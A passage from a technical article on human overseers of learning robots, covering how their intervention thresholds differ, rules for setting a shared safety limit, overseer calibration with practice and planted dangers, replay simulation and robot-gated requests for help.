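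A single model for all overseers can be enough for some purposes. Teegavarapu and colleagues used their progress model as a simulated human to compare six training methods. It ranked the methods in the same order as tests with four real people, while a model based on the quality of single actions agreed less well with those tests. A developer who only wants to know which algorithm learns best may not need to know how overseers differ, but a developer setting a safety limit does.

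Some robotics methods account for differences in how operators act, but not in when they intervene. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addresses the fact that people often solve the same task in different ways. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a robot that learns the average action drives straight at it. In the paper's test, ordinary imitation learning never got past such an obstacle.

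One method uses a network that rates every possible action instead of producing a single answer, so left and right can both get good ratings while straight ahead gets a poor one. It doesn't require demonstrations to be labelled by supervisor. In a simulated cube-stacking task with four different expert programs as supervisors, it completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 for an earlier method that treated the supervisors as alike.

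Accepting several answers is a weakness when the answers are thresholds. The robot can correctly pass the obstacle on either side, but it must either make a move at risk 0.6 or not make it, and treating A's and C's answers as equally valid would leave the limit to chance. In Datta and colleagues' system, the software decides when a robot gets help, so the supervisors have no intervention thresholds and the question doesn't arise.

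Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, take inconsistency as a sign that people's actions are a poor guide. Their method, SiLRI, fits a normal distribution to the actions that people take in each situation. The robot must then satisfy

distance between robot's action and average human action ≤ κ × σ(s)

where σ(s) is the spread of the human actions in situation s and κ is a constant. When the robot breaks this rule, a weight on imitation rises until it complies. Where people agree, the robot has to stay close to them. Where they don't, it can follow its own estimate of what earns the most reward.

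In one task, the robot had to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a hook. People picked it up in much the same way each time but varied when they tried to get it onto the hook. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour, while imitation learning fell to 40% as it received more imperfect corrections. In another task, a skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps per success and an unskilled one 125. After an hour, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time across the two operators and imitation learning 63%. The gap between the operators' results was wider with imitation learning.

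With only two operators, this is modest evidence that the method copes with differences in skill. It is not evidence about thresholds, because the operators had a written procedure for when to intervene. Loosening the constraint wherever people disagree lets the robot experiment with how to hang a knot, but it would be dangerous for a safety limit, where disagreement about whether the arm will break a jar is a reason for caution. A, B and C disagree most at risks between 0.3 and 0.8, so such a method would give the agent the most freedom near the limit.

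### Rules for choosing a limit

Once the team has estimated the overseers' thresholds, it has to choose a limit to enforce. The table below assumes that an overseer accepts any limit no higher than their own threshold. It gives the limit under each of four rules and the share of overseers who would accept it, in a population whose thresholds have mean 0.5 and spread 0.15.

| Rule | Limit | Share of the population that accepts it |
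|---|---|---|
| Strictest of A, B and C | 0.30 | 91% |
| Level that 90% of the population accepts | 0.31 | 90% |
| Median of A, B and C | 0.50 | 50% |
| Mean of A, B and C | 0.53 | 41% |

Following the strictest overseer means the agent never takes a risk that someone on the team would have stopped. But the limit then depends on one person, and possibly on that person's worst measurement. Suppose ten overseers all have a true threshold of 0.5, and the team estimates each from a single intervention with the noise and score error used earlier. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.26 on average, although nobody on the team is that strict. Shrinkage and collecting more decisions before choosing a threshold both reduce this problem.

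The 90% rule is close to the strictest overseer's limit here only because A is near that point in the population. The rule is less sensitive to one unusual person, and a new hire would not automatically change it. But it needs a good estimate of the spread, which three people cannot provide. It also ignores the strictest tenth of the population, whose limits may be the right ones to follow if they are strict because they have seen this kind of arm fail.

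The mean of the three overseers' thresholds depends on an unstated assumption about how to compare their concerns. Under the earlier formula, τ = F / (F + M), a threshold reflects only how bad an overseer considers a false alarm (F) relative to an accident (M). To average the overseers' concerns, the team has to decide how to compare one person's F and M with another's. If it treats an accident as equally bad for all three, it can average their ratios of F to M (0.43, 1 and 4) to get 1.81, which gives a limit of 0.64. If it treats a false alarm as equally bad for all three, the limit is 0.46. The plain mean of 0.53 assumes that F and M add up to the same total for everyone. The intervention data give no reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

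The mean is also easy to manipulate, because an overseer who knows that the team will average the thresholds can exaggerate. If A starts to block everything, the mean falls from 0.53 to 0.43, but the median remains at B's 0.5. The median is therefore a better choice when overseers know that their interventions determine the limit. However, it doesn't reflect how strongly overseers feel, so it would stay at 0.5 even if A moved from 0.3 to 0.1 after seeing an accident.

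Which rule makes sense depends partly on why the overseers disagree. If they disagree about facts, their differences are errors and some form of averaging is reasonable. If they agree about the facts but weigh broken jars against lost time differently, there is no single correct threshold for an average to approximate.

A team can get some idea of which it is by asking overseers how likely a collision is in each anchor clip and whether they would step in. If A says 60% and C says 20% for the same clip, at least one of them is misjudging the danger. If both say 40% and only A would step in, they differ in how they weigh a collision against an unnecessary intervention. The answers will often show a mix of both differences, and people may adjust their stated probability to justify a decision they have already made.

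Researchers who train language models on human feedback face the same choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data, such as who gave it or what they were trying to achieve. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer scores higher the more often people prefer it to the alternatives. Developers who use ordinary preference learning therefore resolve disagreements by this rule without having chosen it.

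Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a warning that people may be judging by different standards, and a cautious developer can use the low end. The developer can treat overseers the same way by estimating the whole distribution of their thresholds and setting the limit near its lower end, as the 90% rule does. Noise can also widen the range, so the warning is more useful if some people have judged the same item twice.

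MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, gives more protection to minorities. It sorts the people who gave feedback into groups with similar preferences, learns what each group wants, and trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. This does not necessarily favour the strictest overseer. If each overseer's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between the limit and their own threshold, the rule sets the limit at 0.55, halfway between A and C, which is more lenient than both the median and the mean. If a limit that is too loose counts four times as heavily as one that is too strict, the rule sets it at 0.40. The rule puts the limit at or below A's 0.3 only if excess caution is given no weight.

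Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, has the developer choose explicitly whose judgments count. A model predicts how each annotator would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for instance by how many members come from each group, and the system returns that jury's predicted verdict. A hierarchical model of overseers could predict each overseer's decisions in the same way. A majority vote of A, B and C would enforce a threshold of 0.5, and a jury with two seats for people like A and one for someone like C would enforce 0.3.

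Someone still has to allocate the seats. People who work next to the arm have a claim to some seats even if they never supervise it, because it could hit them. The training logs contain none of their decisions, so the team would have to estimate their thresholds from anchor clips.

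## Calibrating overseers and standardising when they step in

Modelling the overseers corrects for the differences between A, B and C after they have produced the labels. A team can also bring their thresholds closer together before the labels exist. It can write a rule and have overseers practise applying it before their first shift, then check their decisions during shifts and review them afterwards. It may eventually use a program to decide when to call a person.

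### A written rule and scored practice clips

Overseers told only to step in when things look dangerous must each choose their own threshold. A rule based on a measurement leaves less to individual judgment. One such measurement is time to collision, the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which it is closing. For the arm and the glass jar, the rule could be to take over when the time to collision is less than one second. An arm 20 cm from the jar and approaching at 50 cm a second has 0.4 seconds left, so the overseer should take over. An arm 10 cm away and approaching at 5 cm a second has two seconds left and can continue, although someone judging by distance alone would consider it the more dangerous of the two.

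The rule has to allow for reaction time. If a person needs half a second to react and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a half-second rule comes too late, while a one-second rule leaves 0.3 seconds to spare.

Overseers estimate these quantities by eye, so some noise remains. A bigger weakness is that a rule covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. Where sensors can measure the quantity, the arm's controller can enforce the limit more reliably than a person. The overseer then has to watch for dangers such as a loose cable or a colleague reaching across the table, and overseers probably differ most on these.

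Practice on scored examples can help with such cases. In frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who rate employees, trainees learn what each level of a scale means, rate some recorded examples, and then compare their ratings with experts' scores. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), found an average gain in accuracy of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch and colleagues, 2012) included more studies and found a gain of about 0.5, which makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. The gain could be smaller in robot training, because an overseer may have only a second to decide, while managers can take their time.

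The trainer would show overseers clips with known risk scores, ask whether they would step in, and then reveal the answer under the team's limit. If the limit is 0.5 and practice halves each person's distance from it, A's threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.4, C's moves from 0.8 to 0.65, and B's stays at 0.5. The variance between them falls by about three quarters, from 0.042 to 0.011. B's moment-to-moment noise does not change, so the training would do little for a team whose members already agree on average.

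### Anchor clips and shift limits

The effects of training fade, and overseers' thresholds drift. A team can check for this by repeating the anchor clips from its noise audit at the start and end of some shifts, using enough clips to tell drift from chance. Suppose B's noise is 0.1 and each clip gives one reading of B's threshold. With four clips per session, the difference between two sessions has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a real drift of 0.1 is hard to tell from chance. With 16 clips, the standard deviation is 0.035, and the same drift is fairly clear. At 15 seconds each, 16 clips take four minutes.

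When a check reveals drift, the team knows only that the threshold moved some time after the last good check. All the labels from that interval are in doubt, which is a reason to run short checks often. The clips also need rotating, because an overseer who recognises one will remember the right answer.

Limiting shift length tackles tiredness directly. No study has established how long an overseer of a learning agent can work before label quality falls, so a team would have to find its own limit by comparing clips from early and late in the shift. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. In the earlier example, each handover from A to C raises the threshold by 0.5 at once, far more than B's threshold drifts over a whole shift. A team that shortens its shifts without first training its overseers may therefore end up with less consistent labels. Giving the same overseer frequent short breaks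 avoids this problem.

Overseers also know that anchor clips are a test, so the clips only show how they judge danger when they are paying attention. The team has to plant dangers in ordinary work to find out whether overseers pay attention there too.

### Planted dangers

Airports do this with threat image projection. The software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was fictitious. The system records the share of planted threats that each officer finds. Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

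The measure depends on the planted images looking real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 planted images from one European airport. In the study, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Officers at this airport detected 88% of planted threats. If they detected all of the unconvincing ones because those looked fake, they detected only 82% of the others.

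Overseers who watch through a camera could be tested the same way. While the real arm pauses, the software would show a recording of an arm swinging at a jar. For an overseer standing next to the arm, the team would have to program the real arm to swing at a foam jar. Planted dangers at several risk levels would show how the overseer's chance of stepping in changes with risk, and obvious ones would expose lapses. With 30 obvious dangers, an overseer who misses one in ten has only a 4% chance of catching them all. The software should leave these episodes out of the training data, because the agent did not choose the moves.

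Planted dangers may also improve detection, because they make danger seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues, who ran the mock baggage-screening experiment, tried seven ways to make people miss fewer rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. People searched without feedback for guns and knives that rarely appeared. Partway through, they did a short block in which half of the images contained a target and feedback followed every answer. After this block, they found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

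Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One group had a block of 50 extra trials with frequent targets and feedback. The other had 50 extra targets with feedback scattered through the session. Both groups improved by about the same amount, finding more of the real targets than in a session without extra trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Test dangers scattered through a shift suit overseers better than a block of them, because they interrupt the work only briefly and show when performance drops.

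In a second experiment, people searched for two different letters, and planting targets mainly improved detection of the letter that was planted more often. So if a team plants only collisions with jars, its overseers may not get much better at noticing an arm pressing too hard on the table.

Giving overseers feedback on every decision could raise their threshold for intervening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets raised people's thresholds by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The rise was larger in experiments with feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. The small studies reported the largest shifts, so 1.8 is probably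 too high, but the direction is consistent. Feedback only on planted dangers has the opposite effect, because it keeps reminding overseers that dangers occur.

The twitch of the arm described earlier shows how planted dangers affect an overseer's judgment. When one movement in a hundred ends in a collision, a twitch means a 17% chance of collision. If the team plants enough dangers to make the rate seem like one in twenty, B will put the chance at 51% and step in. B's estimate is now too high, which errs on the side of caution. As before, stepping in is worthwhile only if a collision is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Otherwise, the planted dangers lead to needless interventions.

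Planting cases is not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read every scan. But a second overseer doubles staffing costs, and two people who share a high threshold for intervening will let the same moves through.

### Replaying what would have happened

After an overseer intervenes, nobody knows whether the danger was real. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, estimates this by simulation. When a safety driver takes over, the simulator starts from the car's recorded position and speed and runs the software version the car was using to predict what it would have done in the next few seconds. The simulator then checks whether the car's predicted path crosses anyone else's recorded path.

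A crossing does not prove that there would have been a collision. Suppose the software starts to brake for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The recording shows the car behind keeping its speed, so in the replay that car runs into the braking Waymo car. If the Waymo car had really braked, the driver behind would probably have braked too. In such cases, a model of human reactions replaces the recorded path of the car behind.

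The data cover 6.1 million miles near Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with safety drivers. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay showed no contact. Of the 29 simulated contacts, the driver's takeover had avoided 27, and the other two were real collisions that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Drivers took over for many reasons, and only a tiny fraction of takeovers concerned safety, so these figures do not show that the drivers were too cautious.

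The results depend on the simulator. In one replay, a car drives the wrong way down a road at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or very tired and would not swerve, so the replay ended in a collision that an alert driver might have avoided. The models of other road users also give a single response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary. Waymo calls the simulations informative but not definitive. In a companion document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it rejects relying entirely on either simulation or real driving to decide whether a car is ready.

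A single replay is also a poor basis for changing a label. Suppose A stops the arm when it is 9 cm from the jar, and the arm needs an average of 8 cm to stop, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A replay with the average stopping distance shows no contact, so a reviewer would relabel the move as safe. If the simulator instead varies the stopping distance over many runs, the arm hits the jar in about 16% of them. The team can then compare this risk estimate, which does not depend on A, with the chosen limit. With 100 runs per intervention, an estimate near 0.4 would be accurate to about 0.05, provided the simulator models the physics correctly.

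Reviewing only the moves that overseers blocked makes the labels more lenient, because it corrects unnecessary blocks but misses risky moves that were allowed. Suppose overseers A and C each supervise 1,000 moves with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the team wants moves above 0.5 blocked. A blocks 700 moves, and reviewers relabel 200 of them as safe because their risk was between 0.3 and 0.5. C blocks 200 moves, all above 0.8, and reviewers confirm every one. But C also allowed 300 moves with risks between 0.5 and 0.8, and these stay in the data as safe because nobody reviews them.

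The same applies to an overseer who looked away. Waymo's figures also include every real contact, 19 of them with a safety driver in the car, but would leave out a near miss in which the driver did nothing. To find missed dangers, the team has to score a sample of the episodes in which nobody stepped in. In C's case, a random sample of 50 allowed moves would include about 19 above the limit. With a well-trained agent, dangerous moves are so rare that a random sample would probably contain none, so reviewers should start with the episodes that a risk score ranks highest.

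### Programs that decide when to call a person

Another way to standardise interventions is to have a program, called the gate, determine when they happen. The robot runs until the gate signals a person to take over. The gate applies the same rule on every shift, and nobody has to watch the robot continuously.

In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, the gate calls for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. It measures unfamiliarity by how much several copies of the robot's policy disagree about what to do. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task, with later success counting for less. The team does not choose the cut-off for either measure directly. It sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, and the software computes

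cut-off = the level that a share α of the situations the robot has visited exceed

With α = 0.01, the robot hands control to a person in the riskiest 1% of situations. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to their own and the risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition for returning control prevents constant switching.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot decides when to ask for help, succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. A robot trained with HG-DAgger, in which a person chooses when to take over, succeeded in 57. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because people supplied about twice as many actions per episode under ThriftyDAgger (44 against 20). In a study with ten participants who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an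 average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and choose when to step in. This study is better evidence that letting the robot decide when to ask for help saves attention, because participants supplied slightly fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger and also played a memory game between calls.

A budget fixes how often the robot asks for help, so the level of risk it runs without asking depends on the agent. If the risks of the visited situations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the cut-off for a budget α is m × ln(1/α), or 4.6 × m when the budget is 1%.

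| Agent | Mean risk m | Budget α | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.2 | 1% | 0.92 |
| Later | 0.1 | 1% | 0.46 |
| Well trained | 0.05 | 1% | 0.23 |
| Later, with fewer staff at night | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.69 |

The same gate is more lenient than C when the agent is at its worst and stricter than A when it is at its best. The last row follows a suggestion by Hoque and colleagues that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer people are available. That is a sensible way to ration help with a task, but if a robot can injure someone, the acceptable risk should not depend on how many people are on shift. A team could add a fixed limit and have the gate call for help when the risk passes either that limit or the budget's cut-off. Even with that limit, "risk" in ThriftyDAgger means the risk of failing the task, so an arm that is harmlessly stuck may score higher than one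 about to finish its task by sweeping past a jar.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a system that tries to learn when a person would step in. AIM trains a network on situations in which the expert was in control. The expert's action gets a score of −1, and the robot's action gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Further training spreads these scores to the situations that lead up to a disagreement, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when its action scores above a cut-off. This cut-off is again a quantile, and the software updates it after each demonstration. As the robot comes to act like the expert, its scores fall.

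In a driving simulator, with the same budget of 2,000 expert steps, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert, a neural network, succeeded in 84%. Cai and colleagues used networks because experiments with people take a long time and their results vary significantly between trials. They acknowledge that their method assumes the expert behaves correctly. The experiments therefore left out the inconsistency that a gate would have to handle in practice.

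A gate trained on data from A, B and C would reproduce their differences, and its limit, like a Blocker's, would depend on the cut-off and the rota. These differences affect AIM through its first two episodes, in which a person decides when to take over. The gate learns its first scores from those takeovers. The data contain many examples of what a person would do at a risk of 0.5 if A supervises those episodes, but none if C does.

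The gate would at least apply the same rule throughout a shift, which removes drift and lapses from the timing. But it can also make a lenient limit permanent. If it calls people only above 0.6, A never gets the chance to object to a move at 0.5, and later data would not show that anyone would have objected. Occasional random calls below the cut-off would continue to provide that evidence.

UniIntervene++, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, also automates most of the help. A learned scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program of prepared movements for the task. The scheduler learns from the reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for using either kind of help. It sometimes lets the policy run without help for a while to track how good the policy has become. A person watches and can override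 everything.

Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 14.29% for the next lowest method. The robot was less independent than this suggests, because the two automatic helpers or a person controlled it for 56.04% of the steps on average. In the ring task, however, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as the policy improved.

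The scheduler's reward doesn't measure danger, so safety still depends on the human override and on that person's threshold for using it. With so few interventions, the job resembles long watches for rare signals, where people miss the most. A gate like this leaves overseers fewer decisions to disagree about, but the remaining decisions matter most for safety. A team that adopts it needs planted dangers more than before.

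### Agreement is not accuracy

These measures can all make a team consistent without making its thresholds correct. Suppose C is the most senior overseer and supplies the "correct" answers for the practice clips. After training, A, B and C all have thresholds near 0.7. The noise audit shows hardly any variation, and a Blocker trained on their labels predicts held-back decisions better than before. But by the earlier formula, a threshold of 0.7 implies that a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as an accident, which few people would accept for a robot working near glass or people.

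A team's intervention threshold can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. If the overseers discuss difficult clips together, and most of the doubtful moves they allowed happened to end well, each meeting may make them slightly more lenient. The anchor clips will reveal this change only if the team compares the answers with the original key. Comparing the overseers with each other, or updating the key to match their current majority, will miss a shift they all share.

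Training overseers to the same standard also hides errors in that standard. When A stops moves that C allows, the disagreement is a sign that someone may be wrong. An error in a standard everyone has learned produces no disagreement, and adding overseers does not average it out. This is a reason to have each overseer judge new clips alone before any discussion, and to keep a record of the objections.

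Measuring the overseers' accuracy requires a standard from outside the team. Planted dangers provide one at the top of the scale, because an arm about to hit a jar is dangerous whatever the overseers think. In the middle of the scale, the team can replay moves that everyone allowed and count the collisions. If the overseers consider a group of moves safe and 60% of the replays end in contact, they are misjudging the danger. If they knew the collision rate and still allowed the moves, no replay can prove them wrong, because the dispute is about how much a broken jar matters. Whoever bears the loss should then set the limit, and the trainer's key should follow from that decision.

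### When to train people and when to model them

Calibration takes up the overseers' time for as long as the project lasts. If ten people each work five shifts a week and spend 15 minutes per shift on clips, that adds up to 12.5 hours a week, on top of the initial training. A statistical model takes less of their time, but someone has to build it, and it needs records of who made each decision and some situations that several people have judged. No published study compares the two approaches on the same training run, so the choice has to be based on what each can do.

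Only a model of an overseer's threshold can help with labels that already exist. Training C today doesn't change last month's labels, but the team can reinterpret them by estimating C's threshold at the time. A model may also be enough when the agent trains in a simulator, where a missed danger does no real damage and the team can correct for C's leniency later.

On a real robot, correcting the label after C lets the arm hit the jar does not undo the damage. Training, breaks and planted dangers affect the overseer's decision while there is still time to step in. They are also the better remedy for lapses, since a decision made while looking away contains no information for a model to recover. For three overseers with a clear rule and a narrow task, they may be enough.

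Larger teams have reason to combine training with the model, since training reduces the spread in thresholds and the model accounts for what is left. Both can use the same anchor clips, which let the trainer check for drift and give the model shared situations for comparing people who never work at the same site. The model's estimates can also show who needs more practice and whether the problem is a high threshold, noisy judgment or inattention. The model needs the dates of the training sessions. If C's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.65 after a session and the model assumes a single fixed value, its estimate may be about 0.73, which is wrong for labels from both before and after the session.
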